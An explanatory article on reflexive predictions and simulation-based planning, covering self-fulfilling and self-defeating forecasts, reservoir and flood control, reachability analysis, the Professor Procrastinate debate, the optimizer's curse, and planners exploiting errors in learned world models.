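# Predicting from simulated futures: whether a system can foresee a scenario and rule it out

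## What does it mean to predict from a model of possible outcomes?

A predictive model is a description of how some part of the world changes, precise enough that a person or a computer can work out what follows from a given starting point. Weather services, central banks and chess programs all use such models, and people use them less formally when they think through a journey before setting out. Most of these users examine the futures the model produces and act to reach a good one or avoid a bad one. The prediction then becomes one of the causes of what happens, and may help to bring about or prevent the event it describes. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have written about this effect since at least the 1930s, mostly calling it self-fulfilling prophecy or reflexive prediction. It matters to any person or machine that simulates its options before choosing among them.

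### From one starting point to many futures

Suppose a family is thinking of leaving home at seven to catch a flight whose gate shuts at half past eight. A small model of the morning needs a starting state (the family at home, the clock at seven) and some assumptions about what can follow. Say the drive takes forty minutes on a clear road, there is a one-in-five chance of an accident that adds half an hour, and the queue at security lasts from ten to forty minutes, with every length in that range equally likely.

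These assumptions allow many possible futures. To simulate one, a computer draws a random number to decide whether there is an accident and another to set the length of the queue, then adds up the minutes and records whether the family reached the gate in time. It then starts again from seven o'clock with new random numbers. After a thousand runs, the family will have missed the flight in roughly 133, so the model puts the probability of missing it at about 13%. Statisticians call this the Monte Carlo method. This case is simple enough to check by hand. The family is late only if there is an accident (1/5) and the queue then takes more than twenty minutes (2/3), and 1/5 × 2/3 is about 0.133. Real models have too many interacting parts to work out this way, so people count runs instead.

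The count varies from one batch of runs to the next. With a thousand runs, the typical error here is about one percentage point, and more runs reduce it. But more runs don't correct a bad assumption. If accidents actually happen two mornings in five, the true chance of missing the flight is about 27%, and a million runs of the original model will only bring the estimate closer to 13%.

A *scenario* is a described course of events that may or may not happen, such as an accident on the motorway, a long queue, and the gate shutting while the family are still taking off their shoes. It has no probability attached. A *projection* states what would happen, or how probably, if some condition held, for example "if we leave at seven, there is a 13% chance that we miss the flight". For a departure at a quarter to seven, the same model gives about 3%. A *forecast* states what will happen, or how probably,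 without a condition, for example "there is a 5% chance that they miss the flight". Getting from projections to a forecast requires a judgement about which condition will hold. A neighbour who thinks the family is 80% likely to leave at the earlier time and 20% likely to leave at seven should forecast 0.8 × 3.3% + 0.2 × 13.3%, or about 5%.

Planners work mostly with projections. In *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, Patomäki points out that choosing among economic measures requires some knowledge of what each would lead to. He also notes that several economists who concede how unstable their equations are still defend the resulting projections as useful for policy, although they are "only conditional". The condition is easy to forget in conversation. If a family hears "13% if we leave at seven", but leaves at 6:45 and catches the plane, that doesn't show the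 projection was wrong, because it applied only to leaving at seven.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions do not affect the events they predict. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) gave the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return.

Other predictions affect the outcome by changing what the forecaster does, even if nobody else hears them. The family that does the calculation and leaves earlier has changed its own chances. Merton describes a student so sure of failing an examination that he spends his time worrying instead of studying, and then does badly.

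More often, a forecast changes the outcome by changing what other people do. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, retells an example that the philosopher Buck published in 1963. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it and use their land for other purposes. So many do this that there is no glut, and the price may even rise a little.

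Merton thought such influence was unique to human affairs. For Harel, the process instead requires agents, things that hold beliefs and adjust their behaviour to reach their goals. These agents have nearly always been people, but on his account sophisticated robots or advanced AI systems could qualify.

How strongly an audience reacts to a forecast usually depends on the forecast. The *response function* f gives the true probability f(p) of the event after a forecast p is issued. For the comet, f is constant because no forecast affects the outcome. In the wheat case, f decreases because the more confidently the economist predicts a glut, the more growers switch and the less likely the glut becomes.

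Suppose f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the economist forecasts a zero chance of a glut, the growers plant as they had intended, and the chance of a glut is 80%. If the economist therefore publishes 80%, some growers switch and the chance drops to 32%. If the economist publishes 32% instead, fewer growers switch and the chance is about 61%. But if the forecast is 50%, the chance is exactly 50%. A forecast that remains correct after its release, so that f(p) = p, is a *fixed point* of the response function. Whether a fixed point must exist depends on the shape of f.

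When the response function is rising, a higher forecast makes the event more likely. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank as long as the newspaper puts the risk of failure below 50%, but rush to withdraw it if the figure is 50% or higher. The bank fails with a probability of 2% in the first case and 95% in the second. The newspaper would be right to print either 2% or 95%, so accuracy alone gives the editor no reason to prefer one forecast to the other, even though the depositors would surely prefer 2%.

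A forecast is *self-fulfilling* when it makes the event it predicts more likely than it would have been without the forecast, and *self-defeating* when it makes the event less likely. Both tendencies can operate in one case. Patomäki observes that when a credible institute forecasts higher inflation, workers may ask for higher wages and firms may raise prices, which pushes inflation up, while the government and the central bank may take countermeasures, which push it down. The response function f gives only the net result. A forecast of a precise inflation rate can also push inflation in the predicted direction and still be wrong, because it can set off enough wage and price rises to carry inflation past that rate. The function f would be different for a different audience or a less trusted institute. Harel makes much the same point in logical terms, arguing that a prediction is reflexive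 only in relation to particular agents and their reaction.

### Merton's bank and Popper's oracle

Merton built his essay on a maxim of the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." He illustrated it with an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 with a large part of its assets in liquid form. One Wednesday, two dozen factory workers who are not usually paid until Saturday queue at the tellers' windows because of a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The growing lines alarm more depositors, who also come for their money, and by the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent because people believed it was.

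Merton's definition has a condition that later usage often drops. A self-fulfilling prophecy is "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation", which prompts new behaviour that makes it come true. The initial falsehood matters to him because the outcome hides it. Whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right, and Merton calls the result a "reign of error". His real target was racial prejudice. White trade unionists who regarded Black workers as born strikebreakers kept them out of the unions. With few other jobs open to them after the First World War, thousands of those workers took work from employers whose own staff were on strike. As evidence that the exclusion produced the strikebreaking, Merton notes that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. Much else changed in American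 labour between the before and after of this comparison, but it is the right kind of evidence because it tests whether the "fact" survives when the belief and its consequences change. Merton mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail, only in a footnote.

The condition that the belief must be false at first is hard to apply when there is no clear fact at the start for the belief to get wrong. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, and the crowd then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceable before the attack, so Biggs asks what would have happened if the police had believed otherwise. If the crowd would have dispersed peacefully had the police shown restraint, then their belief was at least arbitrary,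 and it made itself true. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misread the causal order and think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know that this is the reason, so by his account the convention is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Both conditions suit a sociologist who wants to explain how errors persist. They fit probabilistic forecasts less well, even though the event still responds to the forecast. "There is a 60% chance of failure" is not clearly true or false even after the outcome is known. And a forecaster who has worked out the response function and deliberately publishes a fixed point is not mistaken about anything.

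The philosopher Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, used a broader term, the "Oedipus effect", for the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event it describes. He chose the name because in the Greek legend the oracle's prediction that Oedipus would kill his father started the chain of causes that led to the killing. Popper had psychoanalysis in mind. If an analyst's expectations shape what patients say and dream, those responses are poor evidence for the analyst's theory. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, quotes a still wider version, from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, that covers the influence of any piece of information on the situation it refers to. Neither version requires the prediction to be false at first or specifies whether the event becomes more or less likely.

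In the legend, Oedipus's father abandons him as a baby to defeat the prophecy. Oedipus later leaves the couple he believes are his parents for the same reason, and so meets and kills a stranger who is in fact his father. Both men were trying to make the forecast false, so we can't tell from people's intentions in responding to a prediction whether the response function rises or falls.

### Reflexive predictions

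In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers of science tried to define "reflexive" predictions, a term that covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating ones. They settled on a definition from Romanos (1973), which requires that the way someone formulates and spreads the prediction be "a causal factor relative to the prediction's coming out true or false". Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, interprets this to mean that publishing the prediction must be enough to change it from false to true, or from true to false. He calls predictions that meet this requirement *strongly* reflexive and argues that hardly any prediction in the social sciences would meet it.

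Kopec's example is an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten more voters will each toss a coin. If an analyst who expects Jones to win keeps quiet, Jones needs all ten coins to fall his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If she announces her prediction on television, a bandwagon effect brings out 18 extra voters for Jones, so Smith now needs all ten coins. The announcement raises Jones's chance from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, but it is not strictly sufficient to change the winner, because the coins could fall the unlikely way in either case. Kopec therefore defines a *weakly* reflexive prediction as one whose publication changes the probability of the predicted event. In terms of the response function, f(p) differs from the event's probability when nothing is published.

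Kopec's definition may still be too broad. Harel imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in a certain group of journals and publishes the prediction in one of them, which adds the one paper needed to make the number correct. Nobody has to believe the prediction, or even read it, for it to come true. Harel would count only cases in which agents react to what the prediction says.

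Lowe objects that the definition also undervalues some cases. He cites experiments from 1981 in which Marwell and Ames tested the hypothesis that people contribute nothing to a shared good when they can benefit from others' contributions. Most groups gave between 40 and 60% of their resources, but graduate students of economics gave only about 20%. Researchers still dispute whether learning the theory caused the difference, since selfish people may be more likely to study economics. If it did, it moved behaviour much closer to the theory's prediction of zero, while hardly changing the probability that people would give exactly zero. So for forecasts of quantities, it makes sense to ask how far the outcome shifted as well as whether the forecast came true.

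### Seeming more likely and being more likely

When people say that dwelling on a scenario "makes it more likely", they may mean that a person who has projected the scenario in detail now gives it a higher *credence*, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. They may also mean that the chance of the event itself has gone up. Psychologists can look for a change in credence by asking people for their estimates, but finding a change in the event requires observing the event itself. Biggs insists on this in his account of teachers' expectations. He says a teacher's faith in a pupil fulfils itself only if the pupil actually comes to do better, and a teacher who sees improvement that is not there is showing confirmation bias.

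An airline passenger who spends an hour picturing engine failure may board convinced that it is probable, but this doesn't make the engine any more likely to fail. A belief can affect an event only through some causal path, usually what somebody does, and believing that an event is likely can make it less likely. Suppose the family at the kitchen table pictures the shut gate so vividly that a 13% chance of missing the flight begins to feel like an even chance. They leave at a quarter to seven as a result, and the chance drops to 3%.

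## Can a planner rule out a bad future it has simulated?

Leaving earlier made the family less likely to miss their flight but didn't rule it out, because an accident followed by a very long queue would still have made them late. Automated planners also compare plans by simulating them. Whether they can rule out a bad outcome depends on what they simulate and on what happens after they choose a plan.

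### The planning loop

A simulation-based planner starts with an estimate of the current state of the world. It proposes several plans, runs a model forward to predict where each one leads, and scores the outcomes. It then picks the plan with the best score, though errors in the model may have inflated that score. The planner carries out the plan's first action, observes the result and starts again from there.

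Engineers use a version of this loop, called *model predictive control*, to run chemical plants, heating systems and reservoirs. A reservoir controller might plan the gate openings for the next 48 hours but carry out only the first hour. It then reads the gauges and makes a new 48-hour plan. Because every plan starts from fresh readings, the controller can correct a poor estimate of the inflow after an hour.

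Chess programs use *tree search*. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. There are too many sequences of moves to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program and the program will choose its best answer. After playing one move and seeing the actual reply, it searches again.

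A search tree contains a move for each reply the program has considered, while the simplest predictive controllers plan one fixed sequence of actions. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it may meet. "Open the gates at dawn if the river is above two metres" is a simple policy, and it can do better than a fixed schedule because it uses information that only arrives overnight.

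These simulations produce projections, since each output depends on a plan. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) formalizes this for digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep updated with data from a particular physical system, such as an engine or a city. A twin predicts a set of outcomes, one for each sequence of actions, so it never has to make an unconditional prediction. After the user acts and makes a new observation, the twin replaces that set with a new one for the remaining actions.

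### A flood forecast that cannot be right

Problems arise when someone asks for a single number. Suppose a storm is approaching a dam above a town, and a model simulates 1,000 possible sequences of inflow into the reservoir. The town floods in 80 of them (8%) if the gates stay shut, and in 5 (0.5%) if the operator releases water early to make room. The operator's policy is to release water whenever the stated flood risk exceeds 5%.

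If the model gives a risk above 5%, the operator releases water and the true risk becomes 0.5%. Otherwise, the operator leaves the gates shut and the true risk is 8%. No forecast can be correct, because the response function drops from 8% to 0.5% at the threshold without meeting the line f(p) = p, so it has no fixed point. More simulations would not help. Correcting the forecast after each storm would only make it alternate between the two values, with the gates open for one storm and shut for the next.

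The operator is using one number both to decide whether to act and to forecast what will happen afterwards. She could use two projections instead. The model can project a flood risk of 8% if the gates stay shut and 0.5% if she releases water early, and both projections remain correct whichever she does. She can then adopt a new policy of releasing water whenever the projection *for shut gates* exceeds 5%, as it does here, so she releases the water. Anyone who knows the policy can now forecast a flood risk of 0.5%, and publishing that forecast doesn't lead her to shut the gates, because her decision no longer depends on it.

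*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide public forecasting platform, recommends similar wording for predictions that might defeat themselves: "if no action is taken, then ...". This is sensible, but a projection for inaction doesn't show the operator whether acting would help. If an early release only reduced the risk to 7.9%, she would be wasting water for almost no benefit.

With both projections, she can compare the cost of releasing water with the benefit. Suppose the 5 sequences that flood the town after a release are among the 80 that flood it with the gates shut. Releasing water then prevents a flood in 75 sequences and doesn't change whether the town floods in the other 925, but it uses up stored water in all 1,000. On average, the release is worthwhile if a flood costs more than about 13 times as much as the lost water.

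The operator will see only one of these two outcomes for a given storm, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether she averted a disaster. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes simulating individual people both with and without a treatment, and acknowledges that this does not reveal what would have happened to them in the case that did not occur. The simulated outcome is a substitute, and its credibility depends on how well the simulator reproduces observable outcomes.

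### Three meanings of "ruled out"

An operator who says she has ruled out a flood might be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that no flood appeared in the simulations, that the probability of a flood is below some limit, or that no inflow she considers possible could cause a flood as long as she works the gates correctly.

A flood with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs of a model. But if the probability were above 0.3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no floods in that many runs, so an operator who sees none can be fairly confident that it is lower. This reasoning assumes that the runs are independent and that the model draws storms with the right frequencies. It doesn't apply to tree search, where the program chooses which lines to follow. A disastrous line may be missing because the program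 stopped too early or dismissed the first move as unpromising.

A probability limit allows some floods in the sample. Five floods in 1,000 runs suggest a risk of 0.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 1.2% from sampling error alone. If the model is right, that is well below the operator's limit of 5%. But limiting the risk of each decision doesn't keep the total risk low over a career. At 0.5% per storm, the chance of at least one flood in 200 independent storms is about 63%.

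*Reachability analysis* is meant to prove the strongest claim, that no disturbance within stated bounds can cause a failure. In a simplified example, a reservoir overflows at 100 units of water, a storm lasts at most 10 hours, inflow never exceeds 6 units an hour, and open gates release 4 units an hour. With the gates open, the water rises by at most 2 units an hour. Working backwards from the end of the storm, the operator can calculate that with t hours left, any level below 100 − 2t is safe if she opens the gates at once. At the start of the storm, any level below 80 is therefore safe.

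If the reservoir starts at 70 units, she doesn't have to open the gates immediately. With the gates shut, the water could rise by 6 units an hour while the safe limit rises by only 2, so the two would meet at 85 units after two and a half hours. She can wait until just before then, or longer if the inflow turns out lighter, without knowing how likely a heavy storm is.

Engineers extend this calculation to more complicated systems with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They look for the set of starting states from which the worst disturbance will force the system into failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls this set the backward reachable tube. To find it, engineers define a function ℓ(x) that measures how far a state x is from failure and is zero or negative once failure has occurred. For each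 possible path, they record the lowest value of ℓ. V(x) is the highest such minimum that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance, so the controller can avoid failure when V(x) > 0. In the reservoir, ℓ is 100 minus the water level, and V is ℓ minus 2t, which gives 10 at the start.

*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) applies this to robots that plan their own routes. Outside the tube, there is always a control that will keep the robot safe, even under the worst disturbance. The planner can therefore control the robot freely until the robot reaches the edge of the tube, where the safe control has to take over. According to *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020), an advantage of working backwards from the unsafe states is that controllers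 can often do the hard calculation in advance and look up the answer while running.

The proof applies only to storms within the operator's bounds. In the earlier example, five of the 1,000 simulated storms flooded the town even after an early release. If her bounds include those storms and an early release is the best she can do, she cannot prove that the town is safe. If her bounds exclude them, she may be able to prove it, but the proof will not cover those five storms.

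The same choice arises with self-driving cars. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, count a manoeuvre as safe if the space the car might occupy never overlaps with the space other road users might occupy, given the uncertainties and behaviours in their model. They tested the method in drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The technique in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The guarantee does not cover drivers who run red lights, but a car that had to be safe against everything other drivers could physically do would rarely be able to move. There are also too many traffic situations to verify in advance, so Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for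 Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, check each planned path while the car is driving.

The standard method also assumes that the controller knows the exact state of the system. If the gauge reads 84 when the true level is 86, an operator may think she still has time when she does not. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) therefore adds the estimate's uncertainty to the state and enlarges the unsafe region where the estimate is poor. In simulations of a pursuit problem, a small drone, and a simple car, this method nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the controller treated its estimate as exact.

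The drawback is that the guarantee is again probabilistic and applies to each moment separately. A system that is 99% likely to be safe at each of 100 independent moments has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Real moments are not independent, so the chance of failure will usually be lower. But Paudel and Borquez do not establish a limit on it for the whole journey, which they describe as a stronger goal.

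The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The traditional method uses a grid, so with 100 values per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Neural networks can approximate the answer without a grid, but an approximate boundary doesn't prove anything unless someone also bounds its error. Paudel and Borquez cite recent attempts to provide such assurances.

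### Futures the model leaves out

All three kinds of evidence can fail if the model omits a possible outcome. Suppose every simulation assumes that the gates open when the operator presses the button. Then a million runs will contain no jammed gate, the flood risk estimate will not account for one, and a reachability proof will rely on gates that may not open. Replanning helps only if the operator notices the fault while she can still act.

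She also cannot find the gap by checking the model against itself. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* requires a twin's successive predictions to be consistent with each other, and notes that users can test this without data from the real system. A twin that leaves out jammed gates can pass this test. Successful planning can also make the records less informative. After years of early releases, the operator will have little evidence of what heavy storms do when the gates stay shut, even though her decision depends on predicting this.

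A model's omissions can also shape the place it describes. In *Agentic Digital Twins*, Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a city whose digital twin models floods but not heat. Investment, building approvals and insurance assessments then follow the flood projections, which makes the decision to leave out heat look justified and makes it harder to reverse. They don't measure this effect in an actual city, but the mechanism is plausible. Officials can use such a twin to rule out many flood scenarios while giving no attention to heatwaves, which it never simulates.

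### When other people react to the plan

A projection that is right for one person can be wrong when many people act on it, because it leaves out the effect of their doing so. Suppose a jammed motorway takes 40 minutes and a quiet side road takes 25. A navigation app can correctly tell one driver that the side road will save 15 minutes. But if every hundred diverted cars add a minute to the side road and take half a minute off the motorway, sending 3,000 cars that way makes the side road take 55 minutes and the motorway 25.

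The remedy is to simulate the reaction as well. In this example, both routes take 35 minutes when 1,000 cars divert, so if the app diverts exactly that many, none of those drivers has a reason to switch back. Simulating the reaction is harder when several planners act at once. Burr and colleagues describe navigation apps that route drivers around the same congestion and create new jams that none of the apps predicted. They also cite research on electric cars that charge when power is cheapest. This is reasonable for each car, but many cars charging at once can create a surge in demand that destabilises the grid.

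Some twins act on their own projections without a human operator. Burr and colleagues describe a progression from twins that people consult, to systems that adjust machinery themselves, to an imagined city system that controls traffic signals, road charges and routes. Such a system could avoid the app's mistake by choosing its plan based on the traffic it predicts the plan itself would produce. They worry that it could also lock in its own measure of success. If it optimises for the flow of vehicles and the city builds roads to suit, walking and cycling may never score well enough for the system to favour them.

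Burr and colleagues try to show how this could happen with a toy model of traffic. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how readily an app reroutes drivers. Higher settings shorten the average journey but make journey times less predictable, and the combined penalty for long and unpredictable journeys is lowest at about 0.3. Burr and colleagues treat 0.3 as an equilibrium in which the system gets stuck. But they score each setting on the traffic it produces, which shows only that 0.3 is the best choice once drivers' reactions are counted. To show that it is an equilibrium, they would need to hold the traffic produced by 0.3 fixed and check that no other setting scores better on it. If one did, the planner would switch to it and the traffic would change again.

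### Counting on one's own later actions

Most plans have more than one step, and a projection for the first step depends on whether the planner will carry out the rest. Suppose the reservoir operator has a third option: go to bed, get up at midnight and open the gates if heavy rain has arrived. If she does this, the flood risk is 0.8%, and in most storms she saves the water. But she knows from experience that she will turn off the alarm and go back to sleep, in which case the risk is 8%. She has to decide which figure to use when she evaluates going to bed.

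Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) published the original version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). The best-known discussion is Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In Baker's version, from *Knowing Yourself—and Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, the professor is invited to review a friend's new book. He is the best person for the job and is able to do it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review, which is the worst outcome. Declining would be better than that, but not as good as accepting and writing the review.

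*Actualists* think he should decline, because they judge each option by what he would actually do if he took it. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action available to him. Both agree that he could write the review but won't, even if he accepts. They disagree about what he ought to do, which does not affect the projection. A planner who wants to know whether a bad outcome will occur is right to use the simulation to find out, as actualists would, what the agent would actually do after taking each option.

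Possibilism can therefore recommend a first step that leads to disaster. A friend who knows the professor's habits would surely advise him to decline. Possibilists can agree with the friend, because they distinguish the professor's duty to accept and write the review from what he should do given that he will not write it. The philosopher Fred Feldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the best advice may be false. If a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and lives depend on his turning right, they should tell him to turn left.

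Actualism also has an uncomfortable consequence, which is that people's faults can excuse them. Baker adapts an example in which Sarah could prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever with a spider on it. If she tries, she will give up and run, and everyone will die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves immediately, half the workers will survive. According to actualism, she should sound the alarm and leave. Yet she can hardly justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

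Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism by arguing that what the professor ought to do depends on which options are being compared. He ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write the review if the options are complete courses of action. They therefore deny that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each. In a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they add that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, the prediction that he wouldn't write it would be false, and his reason to decline would disappear.

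Baker thinks the problem is more fundamental, because ordinary morality is inconsistent about whether a person's own will is part of the situation he faces. People who overeat are wise to keep junk food out of the house. When they do, they treat their future choices as facts to plan around, even though those choices will also be up to them.

A definition of ability that Smith proposed in 1978 suggests a practical test. Under this definition, an agent is now able to do something later only if wanting now to do it would lead to its being done. The operator who sleeps through her alarm fails this test, even if she sincerely intends to get up. If she can set the gates tonight to open automatically when the river rises, she passes the test and can then use the 0.8% projection.

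Software can also keep putting off an action it has planned. A controller that replans every hour, and gives less weight to water lost later than to water lost now, may calculate each time that releasing in an hour is better than releasing immediately. As long as each hour's delay adds little to the flood risk, it can keep the gates shut all night even though every plan it makes includes a release.

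Much of this debate assumes that there is a definite fact about what the agent would do, although *Probabilism* proposes a solution that leaves the agent's future open. A planner can at least put a probability on its own later steps. If the operator has a probability q of getting up, the flood risk from going to bed is 0.8% × q + 8% × (1 − q). This is below her 5% limit only if q is at least about 42%. If she has got up for only one storm in five, she should release the water before she goes to bed.

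## How far can a planner trust the best future it has simulated?

A planner who picks the simulated plan with the highest projected value may get less than that value. A projection can be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it, so choosing the highest one favours both good plans and overrated ones. Planners can also go wrong by copying past successes that came from luck, by treating their own choices as evidence, or by never testing their beliefs about the plans they reject.

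### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the reservoir operator is choosing among ten plans for the year, whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her model's estimate for each plan is the true value plus a random error with the same distribution. The estimates are unbiased because the errors for any given plan average zero. But if she picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 2.18 on average, while the plan's true value will average only about 1.09.

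The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors, 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the highest of ten estimates averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of the highest estimate is error.

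Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's true value then falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall shrinks slowly as the true values move apart, because the planner picks the best option more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding an error in their simulation. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the average shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. When they differ by 2, the planner picks the best option 92% of the time, but the average shortfall is still 0.21.

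The planner can correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average value of all plans. It multiplies the estimate's distance from that average by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Here that factor is 1/2, so 2.18 becomes 1.09, and on average the chosen plan no longer falls short of its estimate.

Shrinking the estimates can change their ranking only if some are noisier than others. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The first estimate shrinks to 1.0 and the second only to 1.2, so the second plan is the better choice.

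*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the correction requires knowing how uncertain the estimates are and how much the true values vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the correction removes the bias only if the assumptions about these quantities match the world. If the operator thinks her error variance is 1/3 when it is really 1, she will multiply her estimates by 3/4, expect about 1.63 and still get 1.09. She could instead infer the spread of true values from the estimates themselves. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and she knows that errors account for 1, the true values must account for the other 1. But a variance calculated from ten numbers is typically off by almost half, so this gives her only a rough correction.

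Even an accurate model can still overstate the benefit of the policy it is used to choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to find a better policy and reported how much it would help. All but two calculated the benefit from a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new policy. To test this method, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could produce more employment than random assignment. The method still estimated gains of around 60%.

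Published estimates of the gains for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could produce estimates that large when there was no gain, though it doesn't show that the published gains are false. Using one half of the data to choose the policy and the other half to evaluate it doesn't solve the problem, because models fitted to each half can share the same bias. If past assignments were random, researchers can instead look at refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and count how many found work. This uses real outcomes, but with many possible cities there may be few such people, so the estimate can be very noisy.

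### When searching longer makes the plan worse

With 1,000 plans instead of ten, the plan the operator picked would appear to be worth about 4.58 but deliver about 2.29. She would be more disappointed but better off. This result depends on the errors being spread evenly over good and bad plans.

Suppose instead that the model wrongly makes water vanish when the gates open and close quickly, and that one in 100 candidate plans triggers this fault. A planner that considers ten random candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a plan, and one that considers 500 has a 99% chance. The planner will probably choose that plan, since in the simulation it removes the flood with no drawbacks. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

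The problem is especially relevant to learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what follows from a series of actions. Tian, Wen and Li tested planners that use such models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026). In one task, a simulated agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted endings are closest to the goal, and samples 300 more that resemble them. It normally repeats this process for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

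Across 148 problems, the planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predictions kept improving. Of the problems the planner had solved at some point in the first 30 rounds, its final plan failed on 52%.

Much of this came from a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units in the images for every unit of action, but only one unit in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated the effect of each action by half, and the search favoured plans whose actions were too large. Training the model further on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%.

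The problem also occurred outside that dataset. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Frequent replanning also helped. When the planner stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan, it succeeded on 88% of the door problems.

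The model's own predictions were little help in finding the bad plans, because the search had selected plans whose predicted futures looked good. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next. They then penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% without correcting the data.

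Better optimization does not always lead to more exploitation of a model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners, and all of them overestimated their returns by about 2 when planning ten steps ahead. The paper found no evidence that a planner combining gradient-based optimization with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. If the model overestimated every plan's return equally, its projections would be wrong, but the same plan would still rank first.

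But errors that are exactly equal for every plan are a special case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers policies that can vary continuously, for example in how often they choose each action. It proves that if a model's ranking of these policies differs at all from the true ranking, the model must put at least one pair in reverse order, unless the model or the real world makes all the policies equally good. The proof doesn't show that a planner will find such a pair or that the reversal matters much.

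A further result limits the size of the reversals. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states after any action. Let ε be the largest reversal the planner is willing to tolerate, meaning that the model and the real world do not each prefer a different policy by more than ε. There can be no larger reversal as long as the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps it takes into account, is no more than

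H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a model error of δ = 1% and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends the horizon only to 101 steps.

### Mistaking luck for control

Some systems choose actions by imitating past successes instead of estimating the value of each plan. Suppose that in 500 recorded cases someone took a guaranteed payment of 5, and in another 500 someone took a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. About 50 cases end in 10, and all of them are gambles. A system that imitates cases ending in 10 will therefore always gamble and average 1, when it could have received 5 every time. More data won't help, because selecting the winners leaves out the gambles that paid nothing.

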